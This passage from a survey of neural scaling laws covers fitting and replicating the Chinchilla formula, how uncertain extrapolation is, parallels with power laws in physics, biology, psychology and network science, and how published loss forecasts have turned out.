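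Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants by minimising a Huber loss that changes from quadratic to linear at an error of about 0.1%. Typical noise is several times larger, so the method mostly minimises absolute errors. The problem can have several local minima, where no small change to the constants improves the fit even though a better fit exists elsewhere, so they ran the optimiser from 4,500 combinations of starting values and kept the best result.

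Besiroglu and colleagues checked the result in 2024 by recovering the losses from a figure in the Chinchilla paper and refitting the formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The original constants fitted the recovered losses poorly, and the published confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals of that width would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but the original group had probably made fewer than 500. *Ambiguous Fits* attributes the narrow intervals to an optimiser that stopped too early during bootstrapping, which refits the law to many random resamples of the runs to see how much the constants vary.

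The two sets of constants give closer predictions than their values suggest. B is five times larger in the replication, but a larger β offsets much of that difference. Here, too, a higher floor goes with a larger exponent. At 100 billion tokens, the floor and the data term add up to 2.03 with the original constants and 2.01 with the revised ones. At 100 trillion tokens, the sums are 1.74 and 1.83.

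The recommended split of compute differs more. For a budget of about 6 × 10^23 operations, roughly what Chinchilla used, the recommendation is about 90 training tokens per parameter with the original constants and about 18 with the revised ones. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, after estimating the best split with two other methods as well as this formula. Rounding alone can change the recommendation, since raising the original β from 0.280 to 0.284, which still rounds to 0.28, lowers it from about 90 tokens to about 67.

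This sensitivity may make the practical problem look worse than it is. The lowest-loss model for a given budget often lies within the range of sizes that researchers have trained, so they can find it without trusting the formula's constants. *Ambiguous Fits* cites a 2025 analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues that found the recommended ratio fairly robust to discrepancies in the Chinchilla results. Researchers can't check a forecast of the loss at a much larger scale against models they have already trained.

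Few other scaling laws have had a replication of this kind, and many papers don't report enough to allow one. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 described their results with a power law, but only 28 explained how they fitted it and only 19 supplied their analysis code. The papers that stated how many data points they used for each law used between 4 and several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond the data a law remains accurate.

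Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups disagreed over the best split of compute. Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to how each group varied the learning rate during training, which parameters it counted, and a few other training settings. By changing these, Porian and colleagues could reproduce either result. The two laws therefore differ mainly because the measurements behind them differ, and a better optimiser for the curve fit would not have reconciled them.

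### Fits that match the data equally well

An optimiser returns one set of constants, even if very different constants fit almost as well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much the forecasts from such sets can differ. They used collections of 81 to 149 runs from the Chinchilla and Llama 3 papers, a study at Apple, and an open project called Delphi. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to each collection in roughly the standard way, from 3,125 starting points. Then they searched for other sets of constants that fitted at least as well, and picked those that predicted the highest and lowest losses at 300 times the largest training compute.

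Depending on the collection, the two extreme curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a target loss. A planner using the standard fit would see only one of these estimates. The true spread could be wider, because the search might have missed more extreme fits.

Part of the spread comes from poor optimisation. On the same four collections, the misfit of the standard solution was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible value. At the upper end, a curve could fit as well as the standard solution and still be far from the best fit. Trying more starting points usually helped, but 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125 on the Llama 3 runs. So the factors of 14 to 146 measure the ambiguity left by the usual procedure, and the data may be less ambiguous.

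The factors also look larger when expressed in compute than in loss. If excess loss falls as C^(−1/6), 14 times as much compute reduces it by about 36%, and 146 times as much reduces it by about 56%. When excess loss is already a small part of the total, the test loss may change by only a few percent. But the compute figure matters more to someone deciding whether a data centre is large enough.

To measure how far a fit falls short of the best possible one, Mlodozeniec and Frei needed a method that could not get stuck in a local minimum. They rewrote the equation so that raising any of its constants can only raise the predicted losses. For any box of possible values for the constants, the predictions at the lowest and highest corners then bound every prediction inside it. If even the most favourable predictions within those bounds would fit worse than the best solution found so far, the algorithm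 discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the test, until no remaining box could improve the fit by more than a chosen amount. For the five constants of the Chinchilla formula, computing guaranteed limits on the forecasts this way still required too much computation, so they used an ordinary search for the extreme curves.

They could compute those limits for a simpler, artificial example with one resource and ten runs. Two fits with misfits within 1% of the lowest possible implied amounts of compute that differed by a factor of 74.6 for the same loss, again at 300 times the largest run. At that scale, all fits within 1% of the best gave losses between 0.12 and 0.24, a range that better optimisation could not have narrowed much.

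Mlodozeniec and Frei generated the data in this example from a broken power law with no floor, whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 early in the measured range. At 300 times the largest run, that curve gives a loss of about 0.045, well below the range of 0.12 to 0.24 from the near-optimal fits. The fitted form has no break, so it can account for the change of slope only by adding a floor that doesn't exist. A range of near-optimal fits covers uncertainty about the constants, but it can exclude the true value if the functional form is wrong.

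### How much of the error is noise

Random variation between runs would cause much smaller errors if the floor and the form were known. Subtracting a known floor and taking logarithms turns a power law into a straight line, so the standard formula for linear regression applies. Let u be the logarithm of scale, ū its average over n runs, and σ the standard deviation of the noise in the logarithm of the excess loss. The standard error of the forecast at u* is

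σ·√(1/n + (u* − ū)²/S), where S = Σ(u_i − ū)²

For five runs spaced evenly over two factors of ten, the values of u are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, so ū is 1 and S is 2.5. Two factors of ten beyond the largest run, u* is 4 and the standard error is

σ·√(0.2 + 9/2.5) ≈ 1.95σ

| Factors of ten beyond the largest run | Standard error of the forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8σ |
| 1 | 1.3σ |
| 2 | 1.9σ |
| 4 | 3.2σ |

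The error grows slowly, roughly in proportion to the distance on a logarithmic scale. For the curve 2 + 1.5·x^(−0.3), noise of 0.02 in each loss is about 1% of the excess loss at x = 1 and 5% at x = 100. Even if the noise were 5% in all five runs, the forecast of the excess loss at x = 10,000 would be off by about 10%, or 0.01 in the test loss. The curve with a floor of 1.8 in the earlier table differs from this one by 0.10 at the same scale.

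*Foundations of the Scaling Law* notes that estimating the floor adds uncertainty to the forecast. In this example, if the noise is 0.02 in every run and the floor is known, the best fit to the five losses gives a forecast at x = 10,000 with a standard error of about 0.006. If the floor must be estimated from the same five runs, the standard error rises to about 0.06, and the floor itself is uncertain by about 0.10 in either direction. These figures use a first-order approximation and still assume that the power law is the right form.

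Widening the measured range helps more than repeating runs. Four runs at each of the five scales would halve the standard error, from 0.06 to 0.03. Five runs spread over four factors of ten instead of two would give a standard error of about 0.025, even for a forecast two factors of ten beyond the new largest run. The extra compute may outweigh that advantage, since a run at the new upper end is a hundred times larger than any in the original set.

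Noise also affects the forecast more at some scales than at others. If the floor is known, the logarithm of the excess loss forecast at 100 times the scale of the largest run is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the five measured excess losses. The weights are −1.0, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4, from the smallest run to the largest. If the excess loss of the smallest run is measured 3% too high, the forecast is about 3% too low. The same error in the middle run raises the forecast by only 0.6%.

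Random errors of this kind partly cancel, but poor tuning always raises the loss, and Lourie and colleagues found that it affects small models most. Only 8% of the training settings they drew at random came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. They could see no scaling law when they tried 4 settings at each scale, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. A laboratory that tunes all its models equally lightly is therefore likely to overstate the losses of its smallest models most, which makes the fitted curve too steep and the predicted loss for the large model too low.

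## Power laws in other sciences that were explained, or overturned

Physicists, biologists and psychologists fitted power laws to data long before anyone fitted one to a neural network's loss. In each of the four cases below, a power law looked convincing in the original data, and later tests supported or overturned it. Researchers asked whether a theory could predict the exponent in advance, whether the power law held over a wider range, whether individuals followed the same curve as the average, and whether another curve fitted better.

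### Critical exponents

A magnet loses its magnetism when its temperature T reaches a critical value, T_c. Just below that temperature, the magnetisation shrinks in proportion to

(1 − T/T_c)^β

As a liquid and its vapour in a sealed vessel approach their critical temperature, the difference between their densities also shrinks towards zero as a power law. An early theory, in which each atom responds only to the average of all the others, gives an exponent β of 1/2. Experiments gave values nearer 1/3, both for fluids and for magnets whose atoms can point only up or down. Nobody knew why the value was near 1/3, or why two such different materials should share it.

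Physicists made progress before they had an explanation. *Michael Ellis Fisher* (2024), an account of a leading figure in the field, describes how he and others estimated exponents from series expansions and worked out relations between them. One such relation is

α + 2β + γ = 2

where α and γ describe how the heat capacity and the response to a magnetic field change near T_c. Three separately fitted exponents could easily break this rule, so it provides a test without a mechanism. Neural scaling laws have a modest counterpart, since the exponents for parameters and tokens together imply one for compute.

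The explanation came from renormalization theory, which Kenneth Wilson developed in 1971. Take the Ising model, a grid of atoms that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Let t be the distance from the critical temperature, as a fraction of T_c, and let ξ be the distance over which the atoms' directions are related. Now group the atoms into blocks two atoms wide and treat each block as a single atom. Measured in blocks, ξ is half as large. The new grid therefore behaves like the old one at a temperature further from critical, with t multiplied by some factor 2^y:

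ξ(t) = 2·ξ(2^y·t)

The power law that satisfies this equation is ξ ∝ t^(−1/y). In three dimensions 2^y is about 3, so 1/y is about log 2/log 3, or 0.63. The exponent depends on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the material, but not on most other details, such as the arrangement of its atoms, because their effect shrinks with each regrouping. Materials with the same dimensions and symmetry form a universality class and share all their exponents, which is why a fluid's exponents can match a magnet's.

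For the three-dimensional Ising model, the calculations collected in *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* give a β of about 0.326. Measurements on fluids in the early 1970s had given about 0.35, which seemed to contradict the theory. In 1976 Hocken and Moldover measured xenon, carbon dioxide and sulphur hexafluoride much closer to their critical points and found values between 0.32 and 0.33. In the theory, the power law becomes exact only as t approaches zero, which implied that experimenters should measure close to the critical point.

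The theory also predicts when the exponent will change. On a flat sheet, β should be 1/8, which C. N. Yang derived for the Ising model in 1952. In 1973 and 1974, neutron experiments on two magnets made of almost independent layers gave about 0.12, with an uncertainty of about 0.01. Physicists now trust the theory so much that *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (2017) jokes that if a two-dimensional Ising material doesn't give 1/8, "the experiment is wrong!" But a physicist might also conclude that the material belongs to another class, so experimenters can test the theory best where they can establish the class independently.

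In the most precise comparison, theory and experiment disagree. An experiment on the Space Shuttle in 1992 measured the heat-capacity exponent of liquid helium near its superfluid transition as −0.0127 ± 0.0003, while the best calculations give about −0.0152. The gap is about eight times the experiment's stated error, and physicists have not resolved it. Still, few people doubt the theory, because it accounts for many exponents in many materials.

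For language models, the closest equivalent of the layered magnets is Liu's prediction that choosing each token in two stages could raise the exponent. The prediction has not yet been confirmed.

### Metabolic rate and body mass

Simple dimensional arguments in physics had given results that were wrong by small but important amounts, such as the rate at which correlations fade with distance at the critical temperature. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) reports that many physicists count the correction, an exponent called η, among renormalization theory's greatest achievements. Biologists thought they had found a similar departure from a simple argument.

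A warm-blooded animal loses heat mostly through its surface. If animals of different sizes have the same shape, surface area grows as the 2/3 power of mass, so resting metabolic rate should too. *The contribution of metabolic theory to ecology* (Clarke, 2025) notes that Max Rubner's 1883 study of dogs supported this "surface law". Later data usually gave an exponent above 2/3, even for cold-blooded animals, to which the heat-loss argument does not apply.

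In 1932 Max Kleiber fitted metabolic rate against body mass using 13 data points and found an exponent of 0.74. According to *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems* (2026), he later popularised the rounder figure of 3/4 and saw little point in arguing over the difference. The rounding made little practical difference. Across his range of masses, from 0.15 to 679 kg, the predicted change in metabolic rate differs by only about 14% between exponents of 0.734 and 0.75, but by a factor of two between 2/3 and 3/4. However, the rounding gave theorists a simple fraction to derive. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) points out that the key claim in Kleiber's law is the value 3/4, not merely that the relation is nonlinear.

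Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist published the best-known derivation in 1997. They modelled the blood supply as a tree in which each vessel splits into n smaller ones, ending in capillaries that are the same size in every animal. Metabolic rate B is proportional to the number of capillaries. The derivation then needs two rules:

- For the tree to reach all the tissue, the length of the vessels must shrink by a factor of n^(1/3) at each split.
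- If the total cross-section stays the same, the radius must shrink by a factor of n^(1/2).

Going back one level from the capillaries towards the heart, there are n times fewer vessels, but each has n times the cross-section and n^(1/3) times the length. The total volume of blood at that level is therefore n^(1/3) times larger. Repeating this all the way to the aorta multiplies the volume by B^(1/3), and the largest vessels dominate the total. Since the capillaries themselves hold a volume proportional to B, total blood volume grows as

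B × B^(1/3) = B^(4/3)

Blood volume is proportional to body mass M, so B grows as M^(3/4).

Dodds, Rothman and Weitz, in *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism* (2001), tested both the exponent and its derivation. They found that some of the evidence for 3/4 was less independent than it looked. Samuel Brody's influential 1945 collection covered 67 mammals, but the values for 32 of them were mostly calculated from earlier equations. People often cite Axel Hemmingsen's 1960 work as confirmation, but he drew his line for mammals with the 0.73 slope that Kleiber and Brody had reported instead of fitting one. Dodds and colleagues returned to the measurements and split them at a body mass of 10 kg.

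| Mammals | Exponent below 10 kg | Exponent above 10 kg | Exponent for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleiber, 13 species | 0.667 | 0.754 | 0.738 |
| Brody, 35 species | 0.709 | 0.760 | 0.718 |
| Heusner, 391 species | 0.668 | 0.877 | 0.710 |

The exponent for 398 bird species was 0.66. An exponent of 2/3 therefore fit birds and most small mammals, but no single exponent fit all mammals. Only 34 of Heusner's species were above the dividing line, so Dodds and colleagues did not claim to know the exponent there. They also did not propose a new 2/3 law.

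They also found a mistake in the derivation. West and colleagues had said that the rule for vessel radius followed from minimising the energy needed to pump blood in pulses. The equations for that minimum imply vessel walls of negative thickness. After reasonable corrections, the equations give an exponent of 6/7. One can still get 3/4 by assuming the two branching rules, but then the theory assumes its most informative part. When two other critics made similar complaints, Brown, West and Enquist replied that the critics had misread the paper and made serious mistakes of their own. Etienne, Apol and Olff, in *Demystifying the West, Brown & Enquist model of the allometry of metabolism*, described the model as appealing but not generally accepted.

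Savage, Gillooly and colleagues (2004), in *The predominance of quarter-power scaling in biology*, defended the exponent of 3/4 with a larger dataset. They grouped mammals into equal intervals of logarithmic mass so that the many small species would not outweigh the few large ones. This is sensible if the true relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but if it curves, the fitted exponent depends on how the species are weighted.

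It does curve. Kolokotrones, Savage and colleagues, in *Curvature in metabolic scaling* (2010), added a squared term to the fit for 636 species of mammals and obtained

log B = −1.51 + 0.540·log M + 0.032·(log M)²

with B in watts, M in grams and logarithms to base 10. The squared term is about six times its standard error. After a correction for body temperature, the slope rises from 0.57 for the smallest mammals to 0.87 for the largest. A straight line fitted to such data gives roughly the slope at the average logarithmic mass, so collections with more small mammals give lower exponents. That accounts for much of the disagreement between earlier studies. The curve also came close to the metabolic rates of an orca and an elephant, neither of which was in the fit.

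The power law explained 95.8% of the variation in metabolic rate, almost as much as the curve, which explained 96.1%. An analyst who looked only at this usual measure of fit would have seen no reason to reject the power law, even though the local exponent changes by half its value across the range. Analysts can also test loss curves for a changing exponent, after allowing for the floor.

The direction of the curve is a problem for the 1997 theory. In small vessels blood flows steadily, and a different branching rule applies. For animals of finite size, the theory therefore gives

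M = c₀B + c₁B^(4/3)

with both coefficients positive. The first term matters most in small animals, so the slope should fall from near 1 towards 3/4 as mass increases. The measured slope rises. Kolokotrones and colleagues could make the theory fit almost as well as their quadratic by moving the point at which pulses give way to steady flow, but they chose that change after seeing the curve. It would need a test on something else, such as measurements of the vessels themselves.

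The dispute continues, although fewer people now defend one exponent for all life. *Phylogenetically Informed Analysis of the Allometry of Mammalian Basal Metabolic Rate* (White, Blackburn and Seymour, 2009) accounted for the similarity of related species and found support for neither 2/3 nor 3/4. In *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law*, Douglas Glazier describes how defenders have narrowed the law, for example to animals with closed networks of blood vessels. *The myth of the metabolic baseline* cites evidence that exponents vary with lifestyle, temperature, stage of life and activity. Others still treat 3/4 as a useful central value. *Differences in extinction selectivity and their relationship to functional traits*, for example, uses it for molluscs while noting that there is "no clear consensus".

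New derivations of the 3/4 exponent also keep appearing. *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law and the Generalized Metabolic Scaling Theorem* (Marchesi, 2026) derives it from how pressure waves travel through large arteries, and predicts a steeper slope of about 0.9 in small mammals. But Kolokotrones and colleagues found the shallowest slopes in small mammals. Unless someone can reconcile the prediction with that finding, the new theory faces the same objection as the old one.

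### The law of practice

People get faster at a task as they repeat it, but the gains shrink. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom found that a power law fitted the time people took on a wide range of tasks, from tracing shapes in a mirror to rolling cigars. They also proposed a mechanism in which people learn to handle larger and larger chunks of a task, but the larger chunks are useful less often. Psychologists came to call this the law of practice and expected theories of skill to reproduce it.

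Much of the evidence for a power law of learning came from averages over many people. In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort reanalysed 7,910 individual learning series from 475 people in 24 experiments. An exponential fitted better than a power law in every unaveraged data set.

It is easy to see how averaging could create a power law. Suppose that after t practice trials, a learner's time exceeds the best achievable time by e^(−λt), where λ is that person's learning rate. Let the rates vary between people according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, with density

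b^a·λ^(a−1)·e^(−bλ)/Γ(a)

Here a and b set the shape and spread, and Γ(a) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The average over all learners is

(b^a/Γ(a)) × ∫ from 0 to ∞ of λ^(a−1)·e^(−(b+t)λ) dλ

The integral equals Γ(a)/(b + t)^a, so the average is

(b/(b + t))^a = (1 + t/b)^(−a)

For t much larger than b, this is a power law with exponent a, although no individual learner follows it. Fast learners soon have almost no excess time left, so the average increasingly depends on the slow ones, and the group seems to learn more and more slowly. The table shows the case a = 1 and b = 10, in which the average learning rate is 0.1.

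| Practice trials | Average excess time over all learners | Excess time of a learner with rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| 990 | 0.01 | about 10^(−43) |

The result depends on some learners having rates very close to zero. In any real group there is a slowest learner, and once everyone else has finished improving, the average follows that person's exponential. The power law must therefore end, but a psychologist might need a very long experiment to see it end.

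Anderson (1999) listed other objections to power laws in learning and memory. Many early fits left out the floor, and an exponential may fit better once it is included. The law may also fail when people switch strategies partway through. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues pointed out that power laws and exponentials both assume that improvement is fastest at the start, which is sometimes plainly wrong. In most of the experiments they examined, their comparison favoured an exponential that starts after a delay.

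Averaging undermined the law of practice because psychologists had used the law to describe how a person learns. A language model's test loss is an average by definition, so a neural scaling law can be correct even if no single token follows it. The skills model of Michaud and colleagues gets its power law by averaging over abrupt improvements, but the derivation above shows that averaging over gradual, exponential improvements could also produce one. Barkeshli and colleagues' comparison does not rule this out, because they tested a single exponential and not a mixture of many. Only the loss on individual tokens or skills can distinguish these explanations, just as individual records did in psychology.

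### Scale-free networks

The last case is a power-law distribution rather than a relation between two quantities. In a network of web pages, people or proteins, the degree of a node is its number of links. Researchers call a network scale-free if the fraction of nodes with degree k falls as k^(−α), often with α between 2 and 3. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed a mechanism called preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Their model gives α = 3.

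The form of the distribution affects whether a disease can spread through a network. Under a power law with α of 3 or less, the average squared number of links per node grows without limit as the network grows, because a few hubs have enormous numbers of links. In standard epidemic models, a disease can then spread however weakly infectious it is. A log-normal distribution can look much the same in a modest sample, but its average squared number of links is finite, so a disease needs some minimum infectiousness to spread.

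Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 927 networks from biology, technology, transport and other fields with the method of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman. To meet their strictest standard, a network needed a plausible power law covering more than 50 nodes, an exponent between 2 and 3, and no better fit from an exponential, a log-normal or two other distributions. If a complicated network yielded many simple graphs, almost all of those graphs had to pass. Only 4% of the networks met this standard, while 52% showed the weakest level of evidence. Social networks were at best weakly scale-free, but a handful of biological and technological networks appeared strongly scale-free. In the version published in 2019, a log-normal fitted most of the networks as well as a power law or better.

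Several replies argued that the standard was too strict. A theory may predict only that degrees approach a power law among the best-connected nodes. Voitalov and colleagues allowed departures at low degrees and concluded that scale-free networks are not rare. *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) adds a correction to the power law, partly because a sample from a scale-free network is not exactly scale-free. Another objection is that the usual tests treat each node's degree as an independent observation. Linked nodes often have related degrees, so the tests can wrongly reject a power law.

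These are reasonable points, but if the definition allows any departure at low degrees, and few nodes have high degrees, almost any broad distribution can meet it.

*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) offers a better test, borrowed from the study of phase transitions. Nodes in a finite network can have only a limited number of links, so the power law must be cut off somewhere. If the network is truly scale-free, this cutoff should change predictably with network size. The researchers drew random subsets of nodes to make smaller versions of each network, then checked whether one rescaling put the link distributions for all sizes on a single curve. Many networks passed. This is stronger evidence than a loose fit, because the hypothesis predicts how departures from the power law change with size.

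Even a confirmed power law would not show that preferential attachment produced the network. Broido and Clauset note that several other mechanisms give the same distribution, and call degree distributions "weak measures by which to identify generating mechanisms". *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* shows mathematically that networks with exactly the same degrees can be wired in extremely different ways. To identify the mechanism, researchers have to watch a network grow and record whether nodes gain new links in proportion to the links they already have.

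## How forecasts from fitted curves have turned out

Researchers can test a loss curve by fitting it to small training runs and recording the loss it predicts for a much larger run. They then do the larger run and compare the measured loss with the prediction.

### GPT-4 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast the model's final loss. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from the run. It measured loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI calls the forecast highly accurate and plots GPT-4's loss against the fitted line, but gives no numerical error.

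The GPT-4 forecast extended four orders of magnitude in compute beyond the small models used for the fit. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) puts the full range of compute in the plot at about ten orders of magnitude, so the small models spanned about six. If the floor is known, extrapolating four orders of magnitude from runs that span six amplifies random noise no more than extrapolating 1.3 from runs that span two. Keeping the training method consistent across all ten was harder. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training compute, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation.

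OpenAI's claim about GPT-4.5 is weaker. In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025), an interview conducted hours before the model's release in February 2025, Chen said that OpenAI projects performance from all its earlier models, that GPT-4.5 performed as projected, and that added scale was still bringing "the same returns". He gave no projected or measured figures. He also attributed the expected improvement to both more compute and better efficiency, so an error in predicting the effect of one could hide an error in predicting the effect of the other.

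In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow tried to check the claim from outside OpenAI. He related benchmark scores to training compute for eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, assumed that GPT-4.5 had used ten times GPT-4's compute, and found its scores on or above the trend. The result is mildly encouraging, but he made the comparison after the release and used benchmark scores instead of loss. Better training methods, rather than scale, could also have raised the scores.

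### Forecasts published with more detail

Marin, an open project that builds language models, registers some of its forecasts before training. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, it forecast the loss of a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens from runs with 300 times less compute. The actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. Luck may explain some of that accuracy, since *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* reports that a different random initialisation can change a language model's loss by up to 4%. Delphi is also among the collections in which near-optimal fits gave very different forecasts, so the accurate forecast doesn't mean that the small runs determined a single curve.

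Marin fixed in advance how the training settings would change with scale. The model card for a smaller run, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, gives a rule that multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For 600 billion tokens, this factor alone cuts the learning rate to about a fifth. A forecast has to assume that the large run is a continuation of the small ones, and a rule of this kind makes that assumption hold.

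Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes a second registered forecast, a loss of 2.252 for a model that has 129 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them on each token. The run ended with a lower loss, which was good for the project but still a forecasting error.

The most detailed test comes from particle physics. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) trained transformers to classify jets, the sprays of particles from collisions. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to 136 small runs and then trained five larger models.

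| Parameters | Compute relative to the largest fitted run | Forecast loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5× | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10× | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19× | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 37× | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113× | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The average error is 0.26%, but the five measured losses differ by only about 3.5%. Guessing their average for every model would have given an average error of 0.9%, so the forecast is clearly better than a constant, though an error below 1% is less impressive here than it sounds. The fit also matched the small runs about equally well with any floor from 0 to about 0.2, so forecasting successfully at 100 times the compute did not require knowing the floor.

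The test is less clean because Uslu and colleagues measure loss on the training examples. That is fair for the small runs, which used each example at most once. But the five larger models went through the data about 2.8 times, so part of their measured loss comes from examples they had already been trained on.

Other groups test forecasts on large runs that they have already trained but left out of the fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) predicts a model's loss from its size, batch size and number of updates. It reports success at up to 1,000 times the compute of the fitted runs, with smaller errors than the Chinchilla formula. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) uses fits to models with 14 and 30 million parameters to predict the loss of models 2 to 20 times larger. Its typical error is 0.079 in the logarithm of the loss, or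 about 8%, which the paper describes as a clean transfer. By Kaplan and colleagues' compute equation, an 8% difference in loss corresponds to about a fivefold difference in compute. That error might be too large for planning, although the test was demanding and included models trained on the same data up to 64 times.

### Kaplan's split of compute

Kaplan and colleagues' most consequential forecast, about how to divide compute between model size and training data, was wrong. Their fits implied that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found roughly C^0.5. With a thousand times more compute, the best model would be 155 times larger and use 6.5 times more data under Kaplan's rule, whereas both would grow about 32 times under Hoffmann's. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two per parameter, compared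 with 20 for Chinchilla. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) lists GPT-3 among the models that had too little training data according to Hoffmann and colleagues' analysis.

A mistake of this kind is hard to notice, because a loss forecast can come true even when compute is split poorly between model size and data. A company that trains an oversized model may get exactly the loss its curve predicted and never find out that a smaller model trained on more data could have reached a lower loss with the same compute.

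Part of the explanation is how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the embeddings, and Pearce and Song showed in 2024 that this matters most in small models. The effect is easy to derive. In transformers with a fixed ratio of width to depth, the parameters in the layers, N, grow as the cube of the width, while the embedding parameters grow only in proportion to the width, or as N^(1/3). Suppose Hoffmann and colleagues are right that tokens should grow in proportion to total parameters. In a very small model, embeddings make up almost the whole total, so the best number of tokens grows as N^(1/3). Compute without embeddings, 6ND, then grows as N^(4/3), which gives

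N ∝ C^(3/4)

In a very large model the embeddings hardly matter, and the exponent falls to 1/2. Between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the range that Kaplan and colleagues used, the exponent averages roughly 0.65. How parameters are counted can therefore explain more than half of the gap between 0.5 and 0.73, on this rough calculation. Porian and colleagues found other causes in the training settings. The learning rate took too long to rise at the start of training for small models, and the settings needed tuning at each scale.

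Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the disagreement with two-layer transformers by including or leaving out the embeddings. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting and found that each gave a reasonable scaling law. The two results are compatible, because if every count gives a good fit, an analyst cannot use the quality of the fit to choose which count to extrapolate.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that Hoffmann and colleagues' own parameter counts are also ambiguous, by up to 15.2%, but that their main results hold anyway. An error of the same percentage at every model size would change only the coefficient. Leaving out the embeddings removes over 99% of the smallest model's parameters but about 5% of the largest model's, so it changes the exponent too.

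### Recipes and equations that failed

Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, compared two training recipes at Google DeepMind. One rescaled the gradients before each update, used a different activation function, and shrank the weights more strongly. It did better on small models. Xiao fitted a power law with a floor to five runs of each recipe, the largest using 40 exaflops (4 × 10^19 operations), and then trained larger models.

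The modified recipe departed from its predicted curve at about 300 exaflops, and the ordinary one at about 1,000. The fits predicted that the ordinary recipe would overtake the modified one at 4,000 to 5,000 exaflops, but it did so at 200 to 300. Anyone who used the fits to plan a 1,000-exaflop run would have picked the worse recipe. Crossing points are especially hard to forecast, because a small change in either of two nearly parallel curves can greatly change the scale at which they cross. Xiao could not explain why the modified recipe fell behind.

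He did explain a simpler case. A constant learning rate worked as well as one that shrank in proportion to width, up to a width of 1,024, and then fell behind. The first visible sign was a jump in the loss curve near 100 exaflops, where training became unstable. A standard fix inside the attention layers smoothed out the jump, but the constant rate still gave higher losses than the shrinking one. A loss curve can therefore be smooth even when the training recipe is getting steadily worse relative to the best available.

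How well small runs predict larger ones also depends on the details of the training recipe. When Lourie and colleagues let the learning rate decay during training, the squared error of their forecasts fell by 98%. With careful tuning, their laws held to about a factor of ten beyond the data.

Sometimes a forecast is wrong because the equation has the wrong form. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits small Pythia models and forecasts the loss of larger ones on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. A power law without a floor gives a value 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding a third constant, which lets the curve level off, cuts the average error from 22% to 6% on one version of the training data and from 22% to 10% on the other. Forecasts can also be too high, as in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026), where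 the Chinchilla formula overestimates the loss of the largest held-out models.

### Which forecasts get published

| Forecast | Distance in compute | When recorded | Outcome | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss on code | 10,000× | Early in training, not publicly | Close, no figure given | OpenAI |
| GPT-4.5, performance | About 10× | Before training, by Chen's account | As projected, no figure given | Chen, to Kantrowitz |
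| Delphi, loss | 300× | Registered before training | Within 0.2% | Marin |
| Jet classifiers, loss | 5× to 113× | Fitted before training | Within 0.66% | Uslu and colleagues |
| Kaplan's split of compute | Varied | Published in 2020 | Exponent of 0.73 instead of about 0.5 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Xiao's modified recipe, loss | 10× | Not stated | Failed | Xiao |
| Xiao's ordinary recipe, loss | 30× | Not stated | Failed | Xiao |

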